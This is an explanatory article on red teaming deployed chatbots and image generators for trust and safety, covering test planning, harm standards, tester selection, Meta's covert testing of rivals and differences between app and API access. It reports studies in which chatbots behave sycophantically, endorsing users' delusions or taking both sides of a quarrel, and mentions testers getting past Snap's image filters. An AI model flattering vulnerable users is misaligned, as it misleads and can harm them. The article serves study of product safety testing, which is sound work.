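# Red teaming deployed AI products for trust and safety, and the access it requires

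## What trust-and-safety red teaming is

Trust-and-safety red teaming is the deliberate search for harmful behaviour in AI products that the public already uses, such as chatbots and image generators. Testers act as people who might misuse a product or be harmed by it, and record what the product does. Trust and safety is an older field that aims to protect a product's users and the public from harm caused by its content, features or misuse. Online platforms employed trust-and-safety teams well before they offered chatbots. The field's professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes these teams in *What We Do* as the people who develop and enforce the rules on acceptable content and behaviour online.

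Most of the testing is ordinary prompting, in which testers type, speak or upload files to a product through the same interface customers use. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, found this to be the most common form of red teaming for generative AI, based on 26 interviews and three public testing events. The paper calls it interactive prompting because testers often learn from the product's replies and adapt to them.

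### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" came to AI from the military by way of computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government during the Cold War, used red for the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used such teams to assess the security of classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon created red-team units and training centres to teach officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. By the time AI developers adopted the term, it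 could mean either imitating an attacker or questioning a plan.

In August 2023, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, held a public red-teaming event with the leading developers of language models. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". It counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws, so the term covered abusive replies to customers as well as security breaches. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave later that year closely follows the order's definition.

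### The model and the product around it

A model is the trained network that produces outputs. A deployed product is what the public uses, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, memory, account rules and interface. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the AI company Scale AI, uses the broader term "system", which also includes the monitoring, the engineers and the users. The distinction matters, it argues, because the right behaviour depends on the product. An assistant for novelists might reasonably produce material that a maths tutor for children should not, and a safe model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to payments or lets it run code. The paper reports, from surveys of more than 200 evaluations, that most safety tests examine the model without accounting for the setting in which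 people use it.

Following one message shows how much lies between a customer and the model. Suppose a tester has opened an account as a fifteen-year-old girl, and types that she has been skipping meals and wants to keep her parents from noticing. Products differ in which layers they have and in what order, but a heavily defended one might handle the message like this:

1. The product checks the age on the account, or estimates one from the way the customer uses it, and applies its settings for teenagers.
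2. Software adds the developer's hidden instructions, which the customer never sees, along with anything the product has stored from earlier conversations.
3. An input filter scores the message for signs of danger and may stop it there.
4. The model writes a reply. Depending on its training it may refuse, respond with concern, or simply help.
5. An output filter scores the reply and may block it or put a standard message in its place, such as the number of a helpline.
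6. Later, perhaps after the conversation has ended, an automated system or a member of staff may suspend the account or send an alert to a parent.

The tester sees little beyond the product's final response. If that response is a helpline number, the input filter may have stopped the message before the model received it, the output filter may have replaced a harmful draft, or the model may have written the number itself. The tester may also miss a suspension that comes after they stop checking, or an alert to a parent's account if they never set one up.

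Hidden steps in a product can also cause failures. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Singh and colleagues report that observers attributed this to a hidden step that added terms reflecting diversity to users' prompts to counter bias in the model's pictures.

Two products can look equally safe from outside even when one relies on a much weaker model. Suppose one product's input filter stops 90 of every 100 dangerous messages and its model refuses half of the remaining ten, so five harmful replies reach the customer. Another product's filter stops only 50, but its model refuses nine in ten of the rest, so five harmful replies also get through. If the filters stop working, say in a language their builders neglected, and each model keeps refusing at the same rate, the product with the weaker model lets out 50 harmful replies and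 the other lets out ten. Wang and colleagues advise testers who control the safeguards to test each one separately as well as in realistic conditions, because a strong safeguard can hide the weakness of another. A tester with only a customer's account cannot test them separately, but can measure what reaches the public, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

### Whom the tester plays

The fifteen-year-old is a persona, an invented user with an age, a purpose and a history. She represents vulnerable people whom the product may harm. Testers also play people who want help harming someone else, such as a man who asks the product to work out where his former partner lives now that she has moved away and blocked him.

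A flat refusal is a good enough result for the man, but it may fail the girl if it leaves her with nowhere to go for help. The product can also fail her simply by being agreeable, without anybody trying to break it. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of harm, in which sycophantic replies endorse a vulnerable user's distorted or radicalised view of the world. Security terms such as "attack" and "adversary" suit the man much better than the girl. Singh and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes use "adversarial" for malicious conduct and sometimes for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions. Neither meaning fits a teenager confiding in a chatbot well.

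### How much the tester can see

Black-box access means seeing only outputs, as ordinary customers do. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as a filter's score or a log of which layer acted. White-box access means being able to see and change the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure what a model can do rather than what a product will do for a customer. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, experts sometimes received models without guardrails.

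Trust-and-safety testers mostly work with black-box access. Wang and colleagues say that a realistic black-box test should assume a limited number of tries, because the company can patch the product or ban the user. Companies ban honest testers too, which is one reason researchers ask for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith.

### The dispute over the term

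People have argued about whether all this counts as red teaming, and how much it proves, since the term reached AI. Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported exercises, on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with the research literature and public comments to the US standards agency NIST. They found little agreement on the purpose of red teaming, what testers should examine, who should do it, or what should happen to the results. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output.

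Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming, when presented as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries, "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. They objected to its use as reassurance, but allowed that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. They also offered questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

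Critics since then have raised opposite objections to the term. Some think it covers too much. Practitioners with a background in older kinds of red teaming told Singh and colleagues that applying the name to prompting overlooks what those fields had learned. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Sven Cattell, an organiser of DEF CON's AI Village, argued in a 2024 talk that making it harder for a model to say bad things is brand-safety work, that testing for bias is safety assessment, and that neither is really red teaming. By that standard, much trust-and-safety red teaming would need another name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also finds the term overly broad and observes that the line between automated red teaming and safety benchmarking is unclear.

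Others think the practice covers too little. Majumdar and colleagues argue that looking for flaws in a finished model misses the point of red teaming. They think it should begin when someone first proposes the system, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. They call red teaming "performative" when no one fixes the problems it finds. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes current work as covering a narrow range of risks: what is easy to measure, what regulators require, and what has caused a public controversy.

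*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported no pre-engagement stage, scanning or vulnerability analysis. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component. The paper also describes and rejects the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software, needs its own channels for reporting flaws, and would suffer if security people imposed the wrong structure on it during a period of rapid change.

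The merger looks convincing for the man hunting his former partner, but less so for the girl. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams have mainly dealt with harm to organisations, and they advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists when psychological and social harms are in scope. That advice is sensible, but it implies that the methods inherited from cyber red teaming offer little help with the question trust-and-safety teams ask most often.

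A shared definition of AI red teaming would help, but one has been slow to emerge. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, written after the 2023 DEF CON event, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called for a definition covering both security and safety. A year later, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported some gain in clarity but open questions about how to do the work and what it can achieve. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have since registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, whose planned scope includes definitions.

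Defenders of the practice answer the charge of theatre largely by conceding limits to what a red team can prove. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that red teaming is "not a silver bullet" and treats the criticisms as reasons to open it to the public and to third parties. Microsoft answers the complaint that red teaming is too narrow by defining it as probing end-to-end systems, not just individual models. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), the DEF CON organisers agree that one-off exercises are insufficient and want a shared system for tracking AI flaws, like the one for software vulnerabilities. Cattell described the aim as making any break "expensive and short lived". None of these defences depends on a clean result meaning that the product is safe.

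That claim has become harder to make. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then tested how much the instructions affect the findings. They took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model turned each version into 100 attacks on each of five models whose weights anyone can download, and a different model judged the replies.

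Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1% against 18.7%). A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a change in the model under attack. The figures for examples and definitions deserve less weight because those features were not varied separately from the five original texts. Software also carried out all the attacks. Still, two teams could evidently report different weaknesses in the same product because their instructions differed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot show a product is free of harms that testers were not told to look for, and that a success rate cannot be interpreted unless the instructions are published with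 it.

A recorded failure is stronger evidence than a test that finds nothing. If a product even once tells a fifteen-year-old how to hide her missed meals, the transcript proves that it can, whatever instructions the tester was given. The criticism that red teaming is theatre applies most strongly to a company that reports finding nothing and does not say what it looked for.

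## Deciding what to test and who should test it

Most tests begin as a worry too vague to check, such as "our chatbot might be bad for teenagers with eating disorders". To turn that worry into a plan, a team has to name the harm, the user who would suffer it, the product feature that would cause it and the setting. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing with a similar question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

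Suppose the fifteen-year-old who has been skipping meals does not say so this time. She asks for help planning her week's food and mentions that she feels better on days without lunch. A plan for testing the reply might have four lines:

- **Harm:** the chatbot helps her eat less or hide it, or misses the hint altogether.
- **User:** a girl of fifteen who has told nobody and is not trying to trick the product.
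- **Feature:** text chat on a teenager's account, with memory of earlier conversations switched on.
- **Setting:** a general-purpose assistant that she uses at home, on several evenings.

The right answer may change if any of these changes. If her school supplied the chatbot as a homework tutor, a good response might include telling a member of staff. If the product keeps no memory, it cannot connect what she says on Thursday with what she said on Monday, and the team would have to decide whether that counts as a design failure.

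### How Microsoft describes a test

Microsoft's AI red team uses a more formal version of such a plan. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, after more than 80 operations. They describe each test under five headings: the System; the Actor whom testers imitate; the tactics, techniques and procedures they use; the Weakness that lets the failure happen; and the Impact. In the girl's case, the System is the chatbot as a teenager receives it, the Actor is the girl, and the procedure is a conversation of several turns. The Weakness might lie in the model's training or in a filter, and the Impact is damage to her health.

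The Actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is "probably worse" for a product to give harmful content to someone who never sought it than to an attacker who extracts it, yet most research assumes an attacker. In one of their case studies, testers played distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm.

Their main advice is to choose tests by working backwards from the Impact, considering what the system can do and where people use it. Testers who start from a favourite technique are more likely to find whatever problems that technique exposes. A small model that knows little about weapons may not need a weapons test. A model poses more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with fiction. For the girl, a team would first ask what could make her worse (a calorie target, a way of hiding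 missed meals, praise for her willpower) and then which features could provide it.

Several of the other lessons affect the plan. A red team can discover new harms and report them to the people who build safety benchmarks, which give every model a fixed set of prompts and can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. Automation lets a team cover more ground and estimate how often a failure happens, but specialists still have to judge replies about medicine, and only people can judge how a reply might affect someone in distress.

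To test an image generator for gender bias, the Microsoft team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Only the proportion of men and women across the pictures could reveal bias, since a single picture of a male boss is unremarkable. A standard for bias therefore has to apply to a set of outputs.

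### Writing the standard before the test

A plan says where to look. The standard says what separates a pass from a failure, and for the girl's conversation it might run as follows:

1. The product fails if it gives her a target, a plan or a tip that would help her eat less or conceal it.
2. It fails if it praises the missed meals.
3. It fails if the conversation ends without any acknowledgement of the hint or any suggestion of someone she could talk to.
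4. It passes if it avoids all three failures and still helps with the rest of her request.
5. In a companion test, it fails for over-refusal if it turns away an ordinary question about food from a teenager who shows no sign of illness.

Some replies will not clearly pass or fail under these rules. For example, the chatbot might offer a helpline number and then a week-long plan of very small meals. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had trouble classifying replies that opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful material. The team could decide before testing that one failing passage fails the whole reply. If it decides later, a tester may excuse a harmful passage because the rest of the reply is kind, and a manager who has seen the failure count has a motive to narrow the definition of failure.

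People also disagree about what is harmful more than they expect. One interviewee, working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from a widely used test set after disagreeing with their labels. Worked examples help settle such disagreements early. Bullwinkel and colleagues are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to prepare guidelines on users in distress. These will pair each scenario with examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harms by severity.

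*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and does not have the force of formal guidance. It advises teams to define the harm, give examples that meet the definition, and set a threshold above which they will call the model unsafe. A team might decide that more than one failed conversation in 100 will delay a launch. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but writing it down before testing makes it much harder for the team to change it to suit the result.

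### Whose standard?

A team can test a product against the developer's usage policy, the law or an outside body's principles, and what a failure proves depends on which standard the team chose.

If a product fails a test against the company's own policy, it does not do what the company says it does, and the company will find this hard to dispute because it wrote the policy. Passing proves much less, because the policy itself may be bad. Meta had a 200-page internal document in the form a test standard should take, with sample prompts, acceptable and unacceptable replies, and reasons for each. But according to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, a news story drawing on Reuters' reporting, the rules permitted romantic chats with children, so a chatbot could have flirted with a thirteen-year-old and still passed a test based on them.

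Policies also have gaps. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's staff work out, after an exercise, which findings existing policies cover. Where none applies, staff decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes produced an unintended imitation of the user's voice. A team that tested only against written rules could easily have left that out of its results.

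The law provides a standard that the company did not write. Britain's Online Safety Act lists eating-disorder content, along with suicide, self-harm and pornographic content, among the material most harmful to children. Regulated services must assess the risk of children encountering such material and take proportionate steps against it. A transcript in which the chatbot teaches the girl to hide her missed meals is therefore evidence that a child can encounter content the Act lists. The transcript alone would not establish a breach, which depends on whether the Act covers the product and whether the company's precautions were proportionate. If the chatbot instead ignores the girl's hint and cheerfully plans her week, its reply may contain nothing the Act lists.

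Outside bodies can ask for more. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on a range of conditions that affect young people, including eating disorders. It expected the chatbots to recognise warning signs, give suitable guidance and direct the user towards care. The third rule in the girl's standard sets the same kind of expectation. A failure shows that the product falls short of what the group thinks a child needs, but the company can answer that it never promised this and no law requires it.

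How persuasive such a finding is depends on the principles and on who holds them. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media, described the organization's work as rating, educating and advocating. A group that campaigns for new rules has an interest in alarming results, though it may also know far more about children than the company does. If the group publishes its standard with examples, readers can judge for themselves. A team can also score the same conversation against all three standards and report the results separately, so that readers are less likely to mistake a disappointing reply for an unlawful one.

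### What a full exercise involves

Ofcom divides red teaming into four steps: choosing the team and its objectives, writing prompts and entering them, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. It illustrates them with a fictional social media service, popular with children, that wants to add a chatbot producing text and images. The service brings in a specialist in eating disorders and agrees a definition of the harm. It asks the model's developer about known weaknesses and reviews past problems elsewhere on its platform. The team then invents several personas, including a child who stumbles on eating-disorder content while looking for fitness or celebrity material, and another who is already ill and seeks it out.

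Testers write the first prompts by hand, and a language model expands them to 10,000. Automated classifiers then count how many replies contain eating-disorder content. In Ofcom's story, the images turn out worse than the text, so the service adds filters and delays the launch until the filters work.

Ofcom estimates that this would take twelve people 143 working days between them: 43 for planning, 55 for running the test, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report. The figure is for a first attempt and excludes computing and the cost of fixing what the team finds. Planning takes nearly a third of the time, which seems about right given how much depends on it.

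The example works better for the child who goes looking for dangerous content than for the girl who only hints. A reply that misses her hint and recommends a light soup contains no eating-disorder content, so a classifier would count it as safe. Testing for missed hints therefore requires a person to read the conversations. Ofcom also warns that classifiers can mistake supportive advice for harmful material. One developer's tool had flagged pictures of belly buttons as sexual.

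Human testers also have limits. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours. Ofcom adds that audio and video take longer to check, and that testers rarely persist for hours as a determined abuser might. It also says teams cannot easily compare results when each has written its own prompts. In Britain, testers cannot test directly for child sexual abuse material without risking prosecution. Ofcom's ten recommendations include repeating red teaming after every major change and keeping the option to cancel a launch.

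An expert also told Ofcom that companies are less inclined to fix a failure that appears only after a very long conversation, such as one of more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not behave that way. That may be sensible for a search assistant, but a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every day could pass 20 exchanges in one evening. The length of a test should therefore match the habits of the user it imitates.

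### What testers tend to leave out

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* suggests that many tests skip this kind of planning. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who create or reuse sets of prompts for red teaming, and reports that they overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the kind of user.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. Most treated the work as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for as many failures as possible. They rarely asked whom a failure would harm, and tended to assume a user of no particular age or vulnerability. Ten had reused existing sets of prompts, and usually accepted their definitions of harm. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, judging these the most important. The girl's conversation would not appear in such a set, because nothing she asks for is illegal. None of the 22 had worked on red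 teaming with specialists from outside computer science.

Fifteen of these people were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had trained in computer science, so they were not typical trust-and-safety staff. But other teams reuse the prompt sets that such people publish, so those teams' tests leave out the same things.

Interviews with people closer to commercial products had similar results. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Few drew on research about users when deciding what to test. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and differing answers, from teenagers to "only consumers". Both studies are small and neither sample is representative, but they found the same gap in different countries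 and different kinds of job.

### Choosing the testers

The plan should also specify who does the testing. A team investigating eating disorders needs someone who knows how teenagers talk when they are hiding the illness, and that person may not work for the company. The table gives a rough comparison of testers, who vary a good deal within each row.

| Testers | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Exposure to distressing material |
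|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Know the product and its past failures | Low: managers can narrow or stop a test | Salaries; 143 working days in Ofcom's example | Repeated, sometimes for years |
| Contracted firms | Skilled at testing; subject knowledge varies | Limited: the client pays and sets the scope | A fee for each project | Heavy where the work is done in bulk |
| Subject experts | Know the harm; may not know how people use chatbots | Moderate: the company usually selects and pays them | High hourly rates | Usually brief |
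| Government bodies | Law, security and public protection | Independent of the company, though not of politics | Public money | Similar to in-house staff |
| Advocacy groups | Know the people at risk | Independent of the company, but with a cause to argue | Small budgets, so often small tests | Concentrated on the worst subjects |
| Journalists | Investigation; often borrow subject knowledge | Independent, but in need of a story | Staff time | Intense but short |
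| The public | Varied lives, languages and ideas | Fairly high, though organisers set the tasks | Little per person, but much to organise and check | Hard to predict or support |

The weakness of in-house testing is that a serious finding creates work for the testers' colleagues. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when changes were expensive. One said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another team found that it could interrupt the sensors behind a weather-forecasting product. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the red team to stop.

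Where regulators supply a checklist, companies may test for little else. One expert on a government project worked from a list of four or five thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would notice another company instead. Red teams tended to be small and junior. On one project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another all four testers were part-time interns.

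Outside testers can bring expertise and independence. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose testers to suit each product. For GPT-4, it gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. Ofcom reports that 50 experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on GPT-4 for about $100 an hour, which implies total fees of between $50,000 and $200,000. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour for an earlier exercise.

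Ahmad and colleagues say that external experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Some conflict remains, though, because OpenAI selects the experts, generally sets the first priorities and decides which version of the model they see. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also have research or business interests of their own, and that early access can give them an advantage over rivals.

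An expert on an illness may also not know how people talk to a chatbot about it. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that psychologists who advised on an AI therapy product supplied sound questionnaires, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the questions came from a machine. A team testing the girl's conversation would benefit from recruiting a clinician and finding out how teenagers use the product.

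Advocacy groups and journalists choose their own targets. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers posed as three thirteen-year-olds, one of whom asked about eating disorders, and used 20 prompts for each child, fixed in advance. Fixed prompts make the test easy to repeat, but the invented children cannot react to the chatbot's replies. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* reports that the same group later worked with CNN on hundreds of tests about planned violence. Ofcom observed in 2024 that most independent tests had been small or had used models anyone could download, partly because some developers prohibit outside testing and suspend those who try it.

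Government bodies can be independent of the company and still have technical staff. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tests models' capabilities and the strength of companies' safeguards. Its work only partly overlaps with trust and safety, and a security agency may not prioritize problems such as a teenager skipping meals.

### Opening the test to the public

The 2023 DEF CON event showed that developers would let a crowd test their models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes opening more tests to the public. The case for doing so is that a few dozen employees cannot imagine everything that people from different places and backgrounds will ask.

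Snap, the company behind Snapchat, found some support for this when it offered outside hackers a reward for each weakness they found in its AI features. It gave them about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibited and asked them to try to produce the images. According to Ofcom, a member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

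Crowds also produce a lot of material to review. The organiser of one competition told the interviewers for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that the event had generated more than two million interactions, far too many to hire people to check. A crowd of hackers may also include few people who have had an eating disorder. Those people may be the best at testing the girl's conversation, but it could also hurt them most. Public events seem better suited to finding unexpected failures than to measuring how often a known one occurs.

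### Looking after testers

Someone testing the girl's case may spend weeks writing as a child who wants to starve herself and reading replies that encourage her. Most of the employers described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to resign. Interns and recent graduates also did much of the testing, and they are in a weak position to refuse it.

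Employers can take practical steps to protect testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support, and note that the work can be hardest on members of marginalised groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need a way to stop when they have had enough. For its image tests, Snap worked with the security company HackerOne to blur explicit pictures until a tester chose to reveal them. Blurring doesn't work for conversations, because testers have to read the messages to answer them. Rotating roles and limiting hours would probably help more, and a team has to budget for both before it starts.

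### Meta's tests of its rivals

Competitors also test each other's products, and their motives are less clear. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into a Meta project called Cannes. Hundreds of contractors, managed by the company Covalen, opened accounts for fictional under-18s on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They sent prompts and pictures and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026.

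WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more concerned eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. One persona was a girl who wanted to hide an eating disorder from her parents, very similar to the case above. The prompts appeared well chosen for a trust-and-safety test.

Meta called the work "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it does not train its models on such comparisons. A Covalen document described the results as useful for "model comparison and compliance". Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which organises AI testing, reviewed a sample of the prompts. She disagreed that a long project using fake children's accounts was standard. Chowdhury thought it fell into a "governance gray zone", in which a company can use safety as an excuse to undermine competitors.

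All three rivals prohibit this kind of testing in their terms, and none had authorised it. Character.AI said the project broke its rules. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies, but such checks don't show whether those policies protect children.

Some former contractors told WIRED they found the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be creating or storing abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for the magazine thought the prompts did not qualify as such material. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, whose account in *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026) is hostile to Meta, adds that one worker had seen many things they wished they hadn't.

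Meta could have had both motives. It had good reason to learn how other chatbots handled children in crisis, especially as its own rules were attracting criticism, and it stood to gain if rivals did badly. Advocacy groups also use fake teenage accounts and scripted prompts, so Meta's use of them does not show why it ran the tests. Its handling of the results is better evidence. An advocacy group publishes what it finds, and the company concerned can respond. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know that Meta was testing them, so if one of their chatbots told a fictional girl how to deceive her parents in August 2025, Meta had not warned the company that could have stopped it from giving real children the same advice.

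## What access to the product the testers need

Meta's contractors tested rival chatbots through customer accounts, which is slow. Most researchers use a faster method, the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive a reply without using the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily, and 96% of those studies mainly used APIs.

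An API is a good way to answer many questions about a model. It is cheap, lets testers repeat a prompt thousands of times, and gives them some control over the settings. But to make claims about what users experience, testers need to test the product those users have, and the girl who hints at skipped meals uses the app. The API may lack the app's hidden instructions, filters and memory. It has no estimate of her age, no alert to her mother and no rule for suspending her account, so testers can't use it to check whether the alert arrives.

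### How far the app and the API differ

Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek by both routes and collected 57,000 responses. The prompts came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if, for example, it softened deserved criticism, or if the model told both parties to the same quarrel that they were in the right.

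Three of the apps were more sycophantic than their APIs: ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%). DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic than its API overall, and took both sides of a quarrel in 43% of cases, against 82.3% for the API. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of what they counted may be ordinary tact, but tact would not explain why the same model's rate differs between the app and the API.

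Testers can't correct an API result by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between the API and the app changes direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found the same problem in 20-turn conversations where another AI model played a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. With the older GPT-4o model, the ChatGPT app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API did. With GPT-5, the gap was much smaller and the app did slightly worse than the API. The factor of 40 is rough, because each model had only 14 conversations through the app and 14 through the API.

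Results on other behaviour are just as mixed. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API than in the app, although one might expect the app to be more restricted. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the API and web versions of one Grok model gave a pseudo-scientific claim almost the same ratings in November 2025. In another round of tests, the API version still endorsed the claim, but the web version rated it zero. A team that checked the match once and then relied on the API would have missed the change.

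One possible remedy is to recreate the app through the API by adding the app's hidden instructions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried this with publicly circulated copies of those instructions. The average gap between app and API, ignoring its direction, fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the team could not confirm that each app and its API ran exactly the same model. An outside tester would face the same two problems.

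The two largest comparisons also disagree about one product. On the test of whether a chatbot sides with both parties to a quarrel, Klem and Peters found the ChatGPT 5.3 app 24.2 points more sycophantic than its API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues, using a smaller sample from the same collection of quarrels, found the app 3 points less sycophantic, a difference small enough to be chance. Wang's team used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which businesses buy, and switched off memory and other personal settings. Those choices may explain the disagreement, or the product may have changed between the tests. Naming the app therefore doesn't fully describe what a team tested, because the account type, settings and date may also affect the results.

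### What an ordinary account can change

The account tier comes first because it can determine which model replies. A free account may get a smaller model than a paid one, or switch to a smaller one after a certain number of messages. Some people use no account. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT without logging in, so they started with no personal settings. Without an account, the product also had no stated age to act on and no parent to alert.

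The age stated at registration determines which protections the product applies from the start. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026, used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 19. ChatGPT never asked the testers for proof of age. It turned on a setting that reduces sensitive content for accounts registered to under-18s, and teenagers cannot turn that setting off.

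A product may also estimate age from behaviour. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists the signals OpenAI uses, including the topics a person discusses, the time of day and how long the account has existed. A tester who poses as a thirteen-year-old only during office hours therefore gives the estimator a misleading signal. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts registered to adults for seven days, both during and outside school hours, and ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teenage version.

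Linking a parent's account adds more safeguards. The parent can limit sensitive content and switch off memory or image generation, according to Consumer Reports, and can receive alerts. The teenager can break the link, but the parent then gets a notice, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive an alert.

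An account's history is separate from the product's memory feature. Users can usually switch memory off, but the company may still keep a record of the account's past behaviour and use it to decide when to send an alert. Common Sense Media received alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so testing only new accounts would have suggested that the alerts never worked. But a long history may also weaken a safeguard if the product has adapted to a user who likes encouragement and dislikes being told to see a doctor.

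Test results can vary by country and language. The law may require an age check in one country but not in its neighbour, and a helpline number for Ohio is useless to someone in Wales. Filters may also work less well in some languages. Common Sense Media ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, so its findings describe what an American teenager would encounter.

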